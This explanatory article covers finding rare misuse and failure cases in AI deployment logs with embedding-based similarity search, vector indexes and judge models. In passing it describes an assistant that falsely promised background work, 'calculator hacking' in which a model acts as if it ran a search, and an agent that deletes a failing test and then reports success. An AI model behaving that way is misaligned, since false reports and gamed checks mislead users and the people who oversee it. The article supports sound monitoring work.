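# Finding rare harmful or failure cases in large deployment logs using similarity search

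## Why rare cases are hard to find in large logs

A deployment log is the stored record of what users and an AI system said and did in real use. A chatbot's log holds the users' messages and the system's replies. The log of an agent, a system that acts through software tools, also holds the commands the agent ran and their results. Companies search these logs for harmful uses and failures of their AI systems, but many of these are so rare that the obvious search methods work badly. Similarity search instead starts from a few known examples and retrieves the records that most resemble them.

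Misuse investigators do much of this searching. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a team that follows leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*. The team works out what a user was doing, bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve the company's filters. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it had found through automated safeguards and investigators' work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes persistent actors who continually test the safeguards, so some misuse will go unflagged in the logs.

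OpenAI followed a lead from WhatsApp and banned a network of accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). The report doesn't explain how investigators got from the lead to the rest of the network, which is the step that similarity search is meant to help with.

Other searches look for failures in the system's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after internal use revealed failures that pre-release tests had missed. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) used language models to find past ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to judge whether the assistant had caused it. In one, the user waited for hours while the assistant kept promising background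 work that it could not do. In another, the assistant supplied a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, though the request could also have meant deleting only certain cells. An engineer who has seen such a failure once will want to know how many other users encountered it.

### Records, cases and seeds

A record is the unit of a search, and may be a single message, a whole conversation or one action by an agent. A case is a record that actually shows the misuse or failure being searched for. A seed is a labelled case that the searchers have at the start. Prevalence is the share of all records that are cases, and it depends on what counts as a record. For example, if every conversation has ten replies and each bad conversation contains one bad reply, prevalence among replies is a tenth of prevalence among conversations.

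Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups conversations by topic. One group contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but the coordination between accounts did, so a search for individual offending conversations would have found nothing.

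Suppose a company has a log of 100 million conversations. In 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, a user got the assistant to write messages pressing someone for money under a false identity. The company doesn't know this total. It knows of only five of these conversations, from a victim's complaint and a partner's tip, and these five are the seeds for its similarity search.

A rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations is realistic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used a language model to grade samples of real ChatGPT replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, they counted about 322 with fabricated facts, about 35 with "calculator hacking" and about 5 with extremist content. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. With the earlier GPT-5.2, fewer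 than 1 reply per 100,000 had extremist content. These rates are per reply, so they are only loosely comparable with a rate per conversation, but they put 1 in 100,000 within the range that companies already track.

### Why the obvious methods struggle

The simplest plan is to read a random sample. If a fraction p of records are cases, the chance that a sample of n records contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 conversations at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 9.5%. Reviewers would need to read about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and a sample of that size contains three cases on average. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up among 1 million. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) observe in *Needle in a Haystack* that at one case per million records,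 someone must label a million records on average to find the first.

A classifier, here a program that marks each conversation as a case or not, avoids this by going through the whole log. A very good one might catch 99% of cases and wrongly flag only 0.1% of everything else. It would return 990 of the 1,000 cases, along with about 100,000 false alarms from the other 99,999,000 conversations.

Recall, the share of all cases that the classifier finds, is 99% here. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, is only about 1%, or 990 out of roughly 101,000. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged conversation would need almost 1,700 hours. Raising recall would barely help, since even perfect recall would add only ten cases. The classifier needs to raise fewer false alarms. For half of the flagged conversations to be real cases, its false-alarm rate would have to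 fall a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000.

Real filters can fall well short of those figures. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's 2024 classifiers with a second model's ratings. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in one group of "unconstrained" role-play that the second model had rated as concerning. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Later classifiers may do better, but the existing filters of the company in the example have already missed these conversations, and five seeds are very few to train a new filter on.

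Keyword search fails in a different way. A search for "customs fee", taken from one seed, misses the next scam's "clearance charge" and everything written in another language, while it returns many ordinary questions about parcels. The network that OpenAI banned ran romance, investment and gambling scams and also impersonated the police. The stories shared little vocabulary, though users across the network followed the same pattern of inventing a persona, stirring up trust or fear, and asking for a payment. Tamkin and colleagues also report that several of the abuse attempts they found used formats that would have evaded simple string matching.

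The remaining option is to read everything with a strong language model, which can recognise a scam however the scammer words it. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. If each conversation is 2,000 tokens long and the model writes a 100-token verdict on it, the whole log comes to 200 billion input tokens and 10 billion output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so one pass would cost about $2 million. A developer running its own model would pay less than the list price, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 50% discount for work sent in batches, but the bill would still be large, and many times larger for a log of billions of records.

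Small models make reading the whole log much cheaper. At the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Haiku 5.5 would read the same log for about $25,000, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. Many companies would pay that, so cost alone no longer rules out reading every record. But a small model used this way is a classifier, and it would produce the same 100,000 false alarms unless its false-alarm rate were extremely low. Each new question also requires another pass over the whole log.

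### Similarity as a number

Similarity search does its heavy computation once. A model converts each record into an embedding, also called a vector, which is a list of numbers computed so that similar records get nearby vectors. The company can store the vectors and reuse them for any later question.

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

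The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which a person could interpret, but two are enough to show how cosine similarity is calculated. Suppose the first number measures how much a conversation concerns getting money from someone, and the second measures how much emotional pressure it contains. A seed scam is at (4, 3), and a scam with a quite different story is at (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96. An ordinary invoice at (5, 0) scores 0.80 against the seed, and a love letter at (0, 5)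 scores 0.60. A vector at (8, 6) would score exactly 1 against the seed, because cosine similarity ignores length.

The reworded scam scores highest, although it may share no distinctive phrase with the seed. The invoice scores only slightly lower, so in a log where innocent conversations outnumber cases by 100,000 to 1, a few invoices written in a pleading tone will score above some real scams. A record with high similarity is therefore a candidate that somebody still has to check.

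Searching from a seed, or known example, also differs from clustering the whole log. Tamkin and colleagues used embeddings to cluster conversations, which suits an analyst who does not yet know what to look for. They warn that the method is not useful for rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it only picks up patterns that recur across many conversations. With a seed, the searcher can examine the conversations most similar to it, even if there are only a few.

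*Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) reports an early large test of similarity search on images. The test covered 611 visual concepts, with prevalence ranging from about 1 in 500 down to 1 in 50,000. In each round, the search considered only the nearest neighbours of images already labelled. It found nearly as many examples as methods that scanned every image, using as little as a thousandth of the computation for selection. The result depends on the embedding placing examples of a rare concept near one another, which may be more likely for photographs of harbour seals than for disguised requests for scam scripts.

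In a full search of the example log, the company first embeds all 100 million conversations and builds an index for looking up neighbours quickly. Investigators retrieve the neighbours of the five seeds, rank them and label the most promising. Each new case becomes another starting point for the next round. Judges, which are language models that read a record and decide whether it is a case, do most of the checking, and people review some of their decisions. When the rounds stop, the investigators sample the remainder, which is all the records the search did not put forward, to estimate how many cases they missed. Access to the records is limited throughout because nearly everyone in the log has done nothing wrong.

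### Finding cases and knowing how many exist

Suppose the search ends with 600 confirmed cases out of the 1,000 in the log. Its recall is 60%, but the company can't calculate that because it knows only about the 600. It would see much the same results if the log held 650 cases or 6,000. Even a long run of rounds without a new case is only weak evidence that few remain, because the investigators may have found all the cases similar to their seeds but missed a group in another language.

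Investigators need to read different records depending on whether they want to find cases or measure how common they are. To find cases, they should read the records most likely to be cases. Coleman and colleagues call this aim active search and score it by the number of examples found, with no term for examples missed. To measure prevalence, investigators need records sampled at random with known probabilities, including many that look harmless. If 20% of the top-ranked conversations turn out to be cases, that percentage can't be used to estimate prevalence in the log, because the ranking selects conversations that resemble cases.

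Estimating recall by plain random sampling takes a very large number of labels when cases are rare. Marchant and Rubinstein show that estimating a recall R to within a standard error w takes about R(1 − R) / (w²p) labels, where p is the prevalence. For a recall of 60%, a standard error of five percentage points and a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, that is 9.6 million labels. Estimating an overall accuracy of 60% with the same standard error takes only 96, because every record contributes to accuracy and p drops out of the formula. Only cases provide information about recall, and a random sample contains hardly any. Marchant and Rubinstein propose sampling likely cases more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

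A team that is banning scammers can use each of the 600 cases without knowing the total. But an engineer who has to say how many users a failure affected, or whether a fix reduced it, needs an estimate that includes the cases nobody found.

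## Turning log records into vectors

An embedding model turns one piece of text into one vector, so a company has to decide what counts as a piece before it can embed its log. Changing this decision later means embedding the whole log again.

### Choosing and cutting the records

The smallest unit is a single message. Its vector reflects only one request, but many messages mean little alone. A scammer's seventh message may be only "make it sound more urgent", and its nearest neighbours will be messages from people polishing cover letters. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) proposes measuring how much of a request the last prompt contains by taking all the distinct content words in the user's messages and calculating the share that appear in that prompt. If a user typed 40 such words and 6 of them appear in the last message, the share is 15%.

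A vector can cover one turn, meaning the user's message and the assistant's reply, which includes some context, or a whole conversation, which includes all of it. For an agent, the natural unit is one action and its result. A vector could also cover everything one account did. This may suit abuse spread over many conversations, but it would mix a scammer's messages with the same person's recipes and homework. The company can avoid this by making a separate vector for each smaller record and counting how many of an account's records lie close to a seed.

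Smaller units take more storage. With 3,072 numbers per vector and four bytes per number, storing one vector for each of the 100 million conversations in the example takes about 1.2 terabytes. If each conversation has ten turns, storing one vector per turn takes about 12 terabytes, and a search covers ten times as many vectors. Prevalence also falls, to as little as one in a million turns.

Long records may not fit into the embedding model. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, used a model with a limit of 8,191 tokens because many of its conversations exceeded the 256-token limit of a smaller one. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) deliberately embedded only the first ten turns of each conversation and at most 5,000 characters of each message, since users usually establish their task early. That works for sorting conversations by topic, but if the assistant gives dangerous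 advice in turn 11, the vector will not reflect it.

### How one bad turn disappears

Even when the whole conversation fits, a single bad turn may barely affect its vector. Many embedding models compute a vector for each token and then pool them, often by averaging. Suppose, as a simplification, that a conversation's vector is the average of its turns' vectors. A user plans a holiday for nine turns, each with the same vector u of length 1. In the tenth turn, the assistant writes a demand for an invented customs fee. That turn's vector v also has length 1 and is perpendicular to u.

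The average points in the direction of 9u + v, which has length √82, or about 9.06. Its cosine similarity is 9/9.06 ≈ 0.99 to the holiday turns and 1/9.06 ≈ 0.11 to the scam turn. A seed made up only of such demands points along v, so this conversation also scores 0.11 against it, probably below many innocent reminders about unpaid invoices. The scam turn's similarity to the vector of the window containing it would be 0.24 with a five-turn window and 0.71 with a two-turn window.

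Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version. Take k sentence vectors of length 1, and let C be the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between pairs of them. Then the average distance from the sentences to their pooled vector is

1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

The more varied the sentences, the worse the pooled vector represents them. For the holiday conversation, C is 0.2 and k is 10, so the average distance is only 0.09. The pooled vector represents the turns well on average but barely reflects the one turn that matters. A company that judges its embeddings by their average quality could easily miss this loss.

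Real models process the whole text at once rather than averaging sentence vectors, so Gao and colleagues also tested the relationship on one, bge-large. They joined ten sentences at a time from scientific papers, choosing consecutive sentences, scattered ones from the same source or random ones. The more the sentences differed, the further the joint vector lay from them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. They argue that the harm comes from variety rather than length itself, which favours splitting a conversation where its subject changes.

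*Controllable Conversational Theme Detection Track at DSTC 12* (2025) describes a dialogue-analysis competition in which teams tried two ways of supplying context. One team used a window of five turns, and another used the surrounding text within a predicted topic segment. Overlapping windows are simpler and keep a request together with its follow-up, but they store the same text several times. Topic segments fit the theory better, but a scammer who slips a request into a related discussion may not trigger a new segment.

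Similarity scores also mean different things in different models. Gao and colleagues found that the average distance between sentences from the same corpus was about 0.8 with one model and 0.2 with another. With the second model, two random sentences have a similarity of around 0.8, so a cutoff that works for one model may be useless for the other.

### Whose words to include

*PRISM-X* used five versions of each conversation: the first user message, the first assistant message, all the user's messages, all the assistant's messages, and the full exchange. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) describes removing the models' reasoning traces, then joining everything that one party said, either the attacker or the defender.

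For misuse, the user's text contains the request but doesn't show whether the assistant refused or fulfilled it. In the example, a conversation counts as a case only if the assistant wrote the messages, so a search of user text alone would fill the results with refusals. Those may be useful to investigators who want to ban scammers, but not to engineers measuring how often the safeguards failed. For failures, the assistant's text matters more, but an agent's false report of success looks like a true one unless the record also includes the results of its commands.

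### Same topic, different conduct

General embedding models mostly group text by topic, and this central problem remains even after splitting records carefully. Developers train these models largely on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and the two texts nearly always share a topic. But whether a record shows misuse or failure often depends on what someone intended or did, regardless of topic.

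Suppose a poisoner and a nurse both ask how much of a heart drug is dangerous and what an overdose looks like, and a third user asks how to tamper with a colleague's brakes. Let the first number in each message's vector measure medical content, the second cars and the third an intention to harm. The poisoner's message is at (9, 0, 3), the nurse's at (9, 0, 0) and the saboteur's at (0, 9, 3). The poisoner's message has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the nurse's and 0.10 to the saboteur's. A search from the poisoner's message will return every such question from a nurse before the saboteur's message.

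The same thing happens when an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, once in a payroll program and once in a video game. The nearest neighbours of the payroll record will be other payroll records, nearly all of them harmless. In this toy example the third number represents harmful intention, and a ranking method could learn to weight it heavily, but plain cosine similarity gives it no special weight. Sometimes the vector may contain no sign of harmful intention, because the nurse and the poisoner can use identical words, and only other evidence about the user separates them.

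Robot logs provide some evidence that topic strongly affects how embeddings cluster. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) applied BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters embeddings, to written explanations of why kitchen robots had failed. One cluster had the keywords "bread", "slice" and "toaster", and another had "remote", "laptop" and "television". Although the texts described causes, the tool grouped them largely by the objects involved.

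### Rewriting records before embedding them

One remedy is to have a language model describe each record and embed the description. If the description leaves out the subject matter, the payroll agent's record and the game agent's record are both described as "deleted a failing test and reported success", and their vectors are nearly identical.

The prompt determines what the description includes. *Urania* (2025), a system for privately analysing how people use AI, has a model extract each conversation's topics, intent, entities and keywords, and write a summary of up to 20 words. It then embeds only the summary. A 20-word summary of the holiday conversation would very probably mention the holiday and omit the customs fee. The prompt also tells the model to ignore non-English conversations, which would remove many scams from the example search. Both choices are reasonable for studying common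 uses but would be bad for finding rare cases.

Gupta and colleagues had a model explain failures instead. Their method starts from recordings of known failures, each marked with the time of the failure. It keeps the frames around that moment that differ noticeably from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that reads images and text, then writes down a likely cause. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorts the explanations into categories several times, using differently worded prompts, and merges the results into one list of categories. It then assigns each failure to the categories that fit.

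A language model was used to compare the explanations with those of experts. They agreed for 76% of 100 simulated kitchen failures and 57% of 30 recordings of real robots. The merged categories covered all eight of the experts' failure types, for a coverage score of 1.0, compared with 0.625 for BERTopic. The team also used the categories to collect 40,000 extra training samples for a navigation robot in the kinds of places where it had failed. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples came from everywhere.

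Embedding similarity can be a poor way to match failures with one another, even after a model has written down the cause of each. When o4-mini read each explanation and assigned it to a category, it achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86%. Choosing the category with the highest cosine similarity instead gave a score of 32%.

The method also started with easier data than a log search would, because every recording showed a failure, whereas 99.999% of the records in the example are not cases. A model asked what went wrong in a harmless conversation may invent a problem, so it seems safer to ask neutrally for a description of what each party did. A wrong description affects every later search, because it places the record's vector near those of unrelated records.

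A related approach extracts many short features from each record instead of writing one summary. An exploratory project applied it to 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini models. The researchers split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts and its responses. A language model processed each piece separately and listed 10 to 20 notable features, such as "Backtracks in reasoning" or "Hallucinates tool call". The researchers embedded every feature, clustered the features from each type of piece separately, and had a model name each cluster based on 100 of its features.

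Many clusters described the language model's behavior, such as considering whether a scenario was real or role-play, thinking about how many tokens it could still generate, or getting stuck in a loop. The researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters from the features of the user's turns. It mostly failed, and its best results were for obvious links, such as a Portuguese request and a Portuguese reply. This suggests that user text is a weak guide to how the language model behaved, so a search for failures should also embed the language model's thoughts and responses. The project was preliminary, and the researchers did not compare their method with others.

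For the scam search, separate features for "invents a false identity" and "mentions parcels" would let investigators search on the first alone. But they could only search for features on the list, and a model that picks out 10 to 20 notable things may skip a sentence that later turns out to matter. With about 30 features per conversation, the example log would also need roughly 3 billion vectors.

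Having a small model write a short description of every conversation costs about as much as having it judge every conversation for one kind of misuse. The descriptions can also be used in many later searches, as long as the prompt used to write them covered what those searches need.

### Changing the embedding model

The company can also leave the records unchanged and change how the model embeds them. Some models accept an instruction along with the text, for example to represent how the user tries to influence another person. Two teams in the dialogue competition used such a model, called Instructor. An instruction is easy to write, but the model may follow it only loosely, and applying a new one to the stored records requires embedding them all again.

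Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the wanted similarity, is a stronger intervention. Five seeds are far too few for it, but a language model can supply more similarity judgements. *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to *PRISM-X*, trains an embedding model partly on comparisons made by GPT-5. One of its tests is to separate opposite opinions on the same subject, using 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. This resembles the problem of the nurse and the poisoner, although film reviewers usually state their opinion, while poisoners usually hide their intent.

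Gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to new searches. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, fine-tuned two models on BRIGHT, a benchmark in which relevant documents often share few words with the query. The models found over 95% of the relevant documents for the training queries, but 15% and 25% for new queries. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's existing abilities. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, report that recall on a general search benchmark fell by more than 40% after training on one narrow task. A company that tunes its model for romance scams may therefore need to keep the old vectors for all other searches.

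### Several vectors per record

If the trouble is that one vector has to represent everything, a record can have several. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) describes the problem with one pooled vector: a high score can reflect general relatedness while ignoring the local detail that decides relevance. Its method adds multi-vector search to an existing single-vector model, and other models produce one vector per token from the start. The usual score for comparing a set of query vectors Q with a record's set P is

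S(Q, P) = (1/|Q|) Σ max (q · p)

where the sum runs over the vectors q in Q, and the maximum is over the vectors p in P. In words, each query vector finds its best match in the record, and the score is the average of those matches.

With one vector per turn, the scam turn in the holiday conversation scores 1 against a matching query turn, however many holiday turns surround it. The query should contain only the seed's incriminating turn, because the formula averages over the query's vectors and the seed's small talk would dilute the score again. Taking a maximum also makes long records more likely to match by accident, because they contain more turns.

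The main drawback of keeping one vector per token is storage. At 128 numbers per token, a 2,000-token conversation needs 256,000 numbers, 83 times as many as a single vector of 3,072. Uncompressed, the example log would take up about 100 terabytes. Keeping one vector per turn is a compromise that needs less space.

### What a single vector cannot retrieve

*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) also gives a mathematical argument against relying on single vectors. It examines how many dimensions, or numbers per vector, a model needs so that any set of k documents from a collection of n can be returned by some query. Every document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it.

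If two queries return different sets, each must prefer some document that the other ranks lower, and the required gap then forces the query vectors at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them in d dimensions. Since there is one query for each possible set,

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

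where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With 100 million documents and a score gap of 0.2, returning any 10 documents takes at least 71 dimensions, any 100 takes 617 and any 1,000 takes 5,217. The largest embeddings in common research use have about 4,096.

The last figure matches the size of the example log and its number of cases, but it is little help in predicting whether the search will work. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, show that the best achievable gap shrinks as the sets grow. If every possible set of 1,000 must be retrievable, the best gap is about 0.03 in any number of dimensions, so no model could meet the requirement of 0.2. They also prove that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the best gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. More importantly, a company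 only needs to retrieve sets whose members have something in common, and those are a tiny fraction of all possible sets.

Weller and colleagues also built a test set, LIMIT, to see whether real models struggle with simple queries. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has two correct documents from a pool of only 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct documents that appeared among the top results.

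| Model | Type | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | single vector | 3.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | single vector | 2.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embed | single vector | 1.6 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | single vector | 1.3 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 Embed | single vector | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic | single vector | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | several vectors | 23.1 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
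| BM25 | keywords | 85.7 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

BM25, a long-established keyword method, easily beat the embedding models because the queries repeat the documents' words. On a small version of the test with synonyms in place of the original words, BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and fell behind those of most embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it read the small version's 46 documents directly.

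S and colleagues attribute these scores mostly to unfamiliar data, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes, and to a mismatch between the kind of similarity the models measure and the kind the task requires. The number of dimensions does not explain the scores because, as they point out, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to rank k correct documents first if the score gap can be arbitrarily small. For LIMIT that is five dimensions, and the models in the table have 1,024 or more.

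Fine-tuning experiments have given conflicting results on whether single-vector models do poorly on the LIMIT data because it is unfamiliar. Weller and colleagues found that training on similar examples raised recall in the top ten only to 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliar data was not the cause. S and colleagues raised it from about 1% to 40%. Some of the difference may be because they split the data at random, while Weller's team trained on liked items that never appeared in the test. Multi-vector models reached 98% after the same kind of training, far above either single-vector result.

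S and colleagues also found that single-vector recall in the top ten dropped by roughly 20% when they added a million unrelated passages to a collection of scientific abstracts. This finding may matter more for large logs, because each added document is another chance for an irrelevant one to outscore a correct result, and a log of 100 million conversations offers a hundred times as many chances as the million added passages did.

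Theorists have since shown that several vectors can do things that one vector of any practical size cannot. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proved this for reproducing multi-vector scores. But search only requires ranking documents correctly, and *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed that single vectors of modest size can do this for the documents in that proof's hard example. The paper also identified a different family of queries for which correct ranking takes exponentially many dimensions with one vector, but only a moderate total size with several.

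Those queries combine conditions, each of which a document can satisfy in several ways. The scam definition has the same form. It requires a false identity or an invented emergency, the use of affection or fear, and a request for cash or gift cards. With several vectors, each condition can have its own query vector that matches any of the acceptable alternatives, and only a record that satisfies every condition gets the full score. On a shopping benchmark of this kind with 50,000 products, Agarwal and colleagues found that multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector ones before fine-tuning and about twice as high after it.

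Still, searches usually find fewer relevant documents than single vectors allow. Wikum and colleagues took the stored document vectors of 20 datasets and used the known answers to calculate a good query vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while query vectors from trained models rarely retrieved more than 50%. The clear exception was a dataset with a median of 529 relevant documents per query, closer than the others to the 1,000 cases in the example log. In hundreds of dimensions, it is also easy to find a query vector that picks out a handful of documents, even if their vectors have little in common.

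Investigators searching a log can calculate a query vector from labelled records, much as Wikum's team did, instead of depending on a model to produce one from a written question. But Wikum's team knew every right answer. Investigators have only the five seeds, and a great many query vectors would rank those at the top while ordering the other records differently.

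## Searching for neighbours among billions of vectors

Once investigators have a query vector, they need to find the stored vectors closest to it. Exact search compares the query with every stored vector and keeps the best matches. If each of the 100 million conversations in the example has a vector of 1,024 numbers, one query takes about 102 billion multiplications, and the vectors fill about 410 GB at four bytes per number.

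One large server can handle that. A machine that reads 100 GB per second from memory can compare all the vectors with all five seeds in a single pass of about four seconds, which is fast enough for investigators who search a few times a day. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, describe a popular open-source toolkit for vector search, and their first advice on choosing an index is to decide whether you need one at all. The company could search the example log without an index.

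The vectors for a log of 10 billion records fill 41 TB, and reading them from a drive at 5 GB per second takes over two hours. A company may also want a search tool that answers many employees' queries within a second. Approximate search helps with both by organising the vectors into an index beforehand, so that each query examines only a small part of them. However, it misses some of the true neighbours.

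Investigators also have to choose whether to request a fixed number of neighbours or everything within a set distance (range search). A search for 100 neighbours will return only part of a group of 300 similar scams, whereas range search returns the whole group if the distance is right. Douze and colleagues report that content moderation systems typically use range search. These systems store labelled examples of forbidden images and videos in an index, then check whether each new upload lies close to one of them.

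### Hashing

Locality-sensitive hashing gives each vector a short code, chosen so that nearby vectors often get the same one. For cosine similarity, the index draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector lies on, as a 1 or a 0. Two vectors at an angle θ (in radians) fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/π, so with b planes they share a code with probability

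(1 − θ/π)^b

The search then compares a query only with the vectors that share its code. With 22 planes there are about 4.2 million codes, and each holds 24 of the 100 million vectors on average. The reworded scam from the two-number example had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the seed, so it has a 12% chance of sharing the seed's code. The invoice, at 0.80, has a 0.6% chance. With 20 independent sets of planes, the chance of finding the reworded scam rises to 93%, and the chance of finding the invoice to 12%. Each set needs its own table with an entry for every record.

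Hashing lets anyone calculate the chance of a miss in advance, but random planes take no account of where the data lie. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 index programs on modern embeddings and found that hashing was much slower than clustering or graphs at the same accuracy. Learned codes can do better. *NeuRoute* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) trained a small network to produce the codes and clustered the vectors that shared one. On a billion image vectors, its index found 90.3% of the ten nearest neighbours at 2,414 queries per second and took under an hour to build. Those vectors had only 128 numbers each, far fewer than most text embeddings.

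### Inverted lists and compressed vectors

An inverted-list index, or IVF, first clusters the vectors. It stores each vector in a list under the nearest cluster centre. A query is compared with the centres, and the search then reads only the lists whose centres are closest. With N vectors in K equal lists, of which the search reads P, the number of comparisons is

K + P × N/K

The number of comparisons is smallest when K = √(PN). For the example log, searching 16 lists per query, the best choice is 40,000 lists of 2,500 vectors, which takes 80,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. Real lists differ in size, and Douze and colleagues got the fastest searches with more lists, about 15 to 20 times √N. When they aimed to find the single nearest vector for 90% of queries, searching a collection ten times larger took only about 2.2 times as long.

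With this index, the search will miss a scam that lies close to the seed but just across a border, in a list that the search doesn't read.

Inverted lists reduce the number of comparisons but not the 410 GB of storage. Product quantisation reduces the storage by splitting each vector of 1,024 numbers into, say, 64 pieces of 16 numbers. For each position, the index learns 256 typical pieces from the data and replaces each real piece with the ID of the most similar typical one. Each ID fits in one byte, so a vector shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 64 and the whole log to 6.4 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory. Scoring is also fast because the search computes the dot products between each piece of the query and the 256 typical pieces for its position only once. Each stored vector then needs only 64 table look-ups and a sum.

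The scores are now approximate, and records with slightly different vectors can get identical codes. This can severely limit accuracy. *PIMCQG* (2026) tested two systems of this kind on two collections of a billion vectors each and found that their speed dropped sharply once they had to find more than about 61% of the true neighbours on one collection and 67% on the other.

The usual remedy is to make a shortlist with the compressed vectors and re-rank it with the full ones, so the company has to store both. For 150 million image vectors, *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ* (2026) reports a total of 73.3 GB for product quantisation with re-ranking, against 18.0 GB for RaBitQ, a newer compression method that doesn't need the full vectors. But the full vectors can stay on disk, because each query reads only a few of them. *Toward a Scientific Discovery Engine for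 Weather and Climate Data* (2026) describes an index of 23.55 million vectors that would fill 72 GB uncompressed. It ran in about 3 GiB of memory and found over 92% of the ten nearest neighbours, and queries took under 100 milliseconds on average.

RaBitQ rotates the vectors at random and, in its simplest form, keeps only the sign of each number, which takes one bit. The random rotation makes it possible to calculate the likely error in an estimated distance. *RaBitQ-SSD* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) kept only part of each code in memory and the rest on a solid-state drive. It answered over 3,000 queries per second at 90% accuracy on 10 billion vectors of 1,024 numbers each, using one server with one drive. Searching a log of billions of records therefore no longer requires a large cluster of machines, though embedding the log still takes a great deal of computation.

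### Neighbour graphs

A graph index links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links to find others. The best-known version is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which *ACORN* (2024) describes. Its graph has several layers. The bottom layer contains every vector, and each vector in a layer has a 1 in M chance of also being in the layer above, where M is a setting for the number of links. With M = 32 and 100 million vectors, the second layer has about 3 million vectors, the third about 98,000, and the top one only a few.

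A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the query. When no link leads closer, it drops down a layer and continues from there. The links in the upper layers are long, so the search covers most of the distance to the query in a few steps. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far, follows their links, and stops when the list no longer improves.

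In the *VIBE* comparison, a graph index was the fastest at 95% accuracy on all eleven collections where the queries resembled the stored data. *ANNLib* (2026) reports reaching 98.8% accuracy with graphs on a billion vectors. But graphs take longer to build and need more storage. The bottom layer allows 2M links per vector, which would take 26 GB for the example log, on top of the vectors. Xu and colleagues' index was up to 10 times faster to build than DiskANN, a graph index designed for drives, and up to 7 times smaller.

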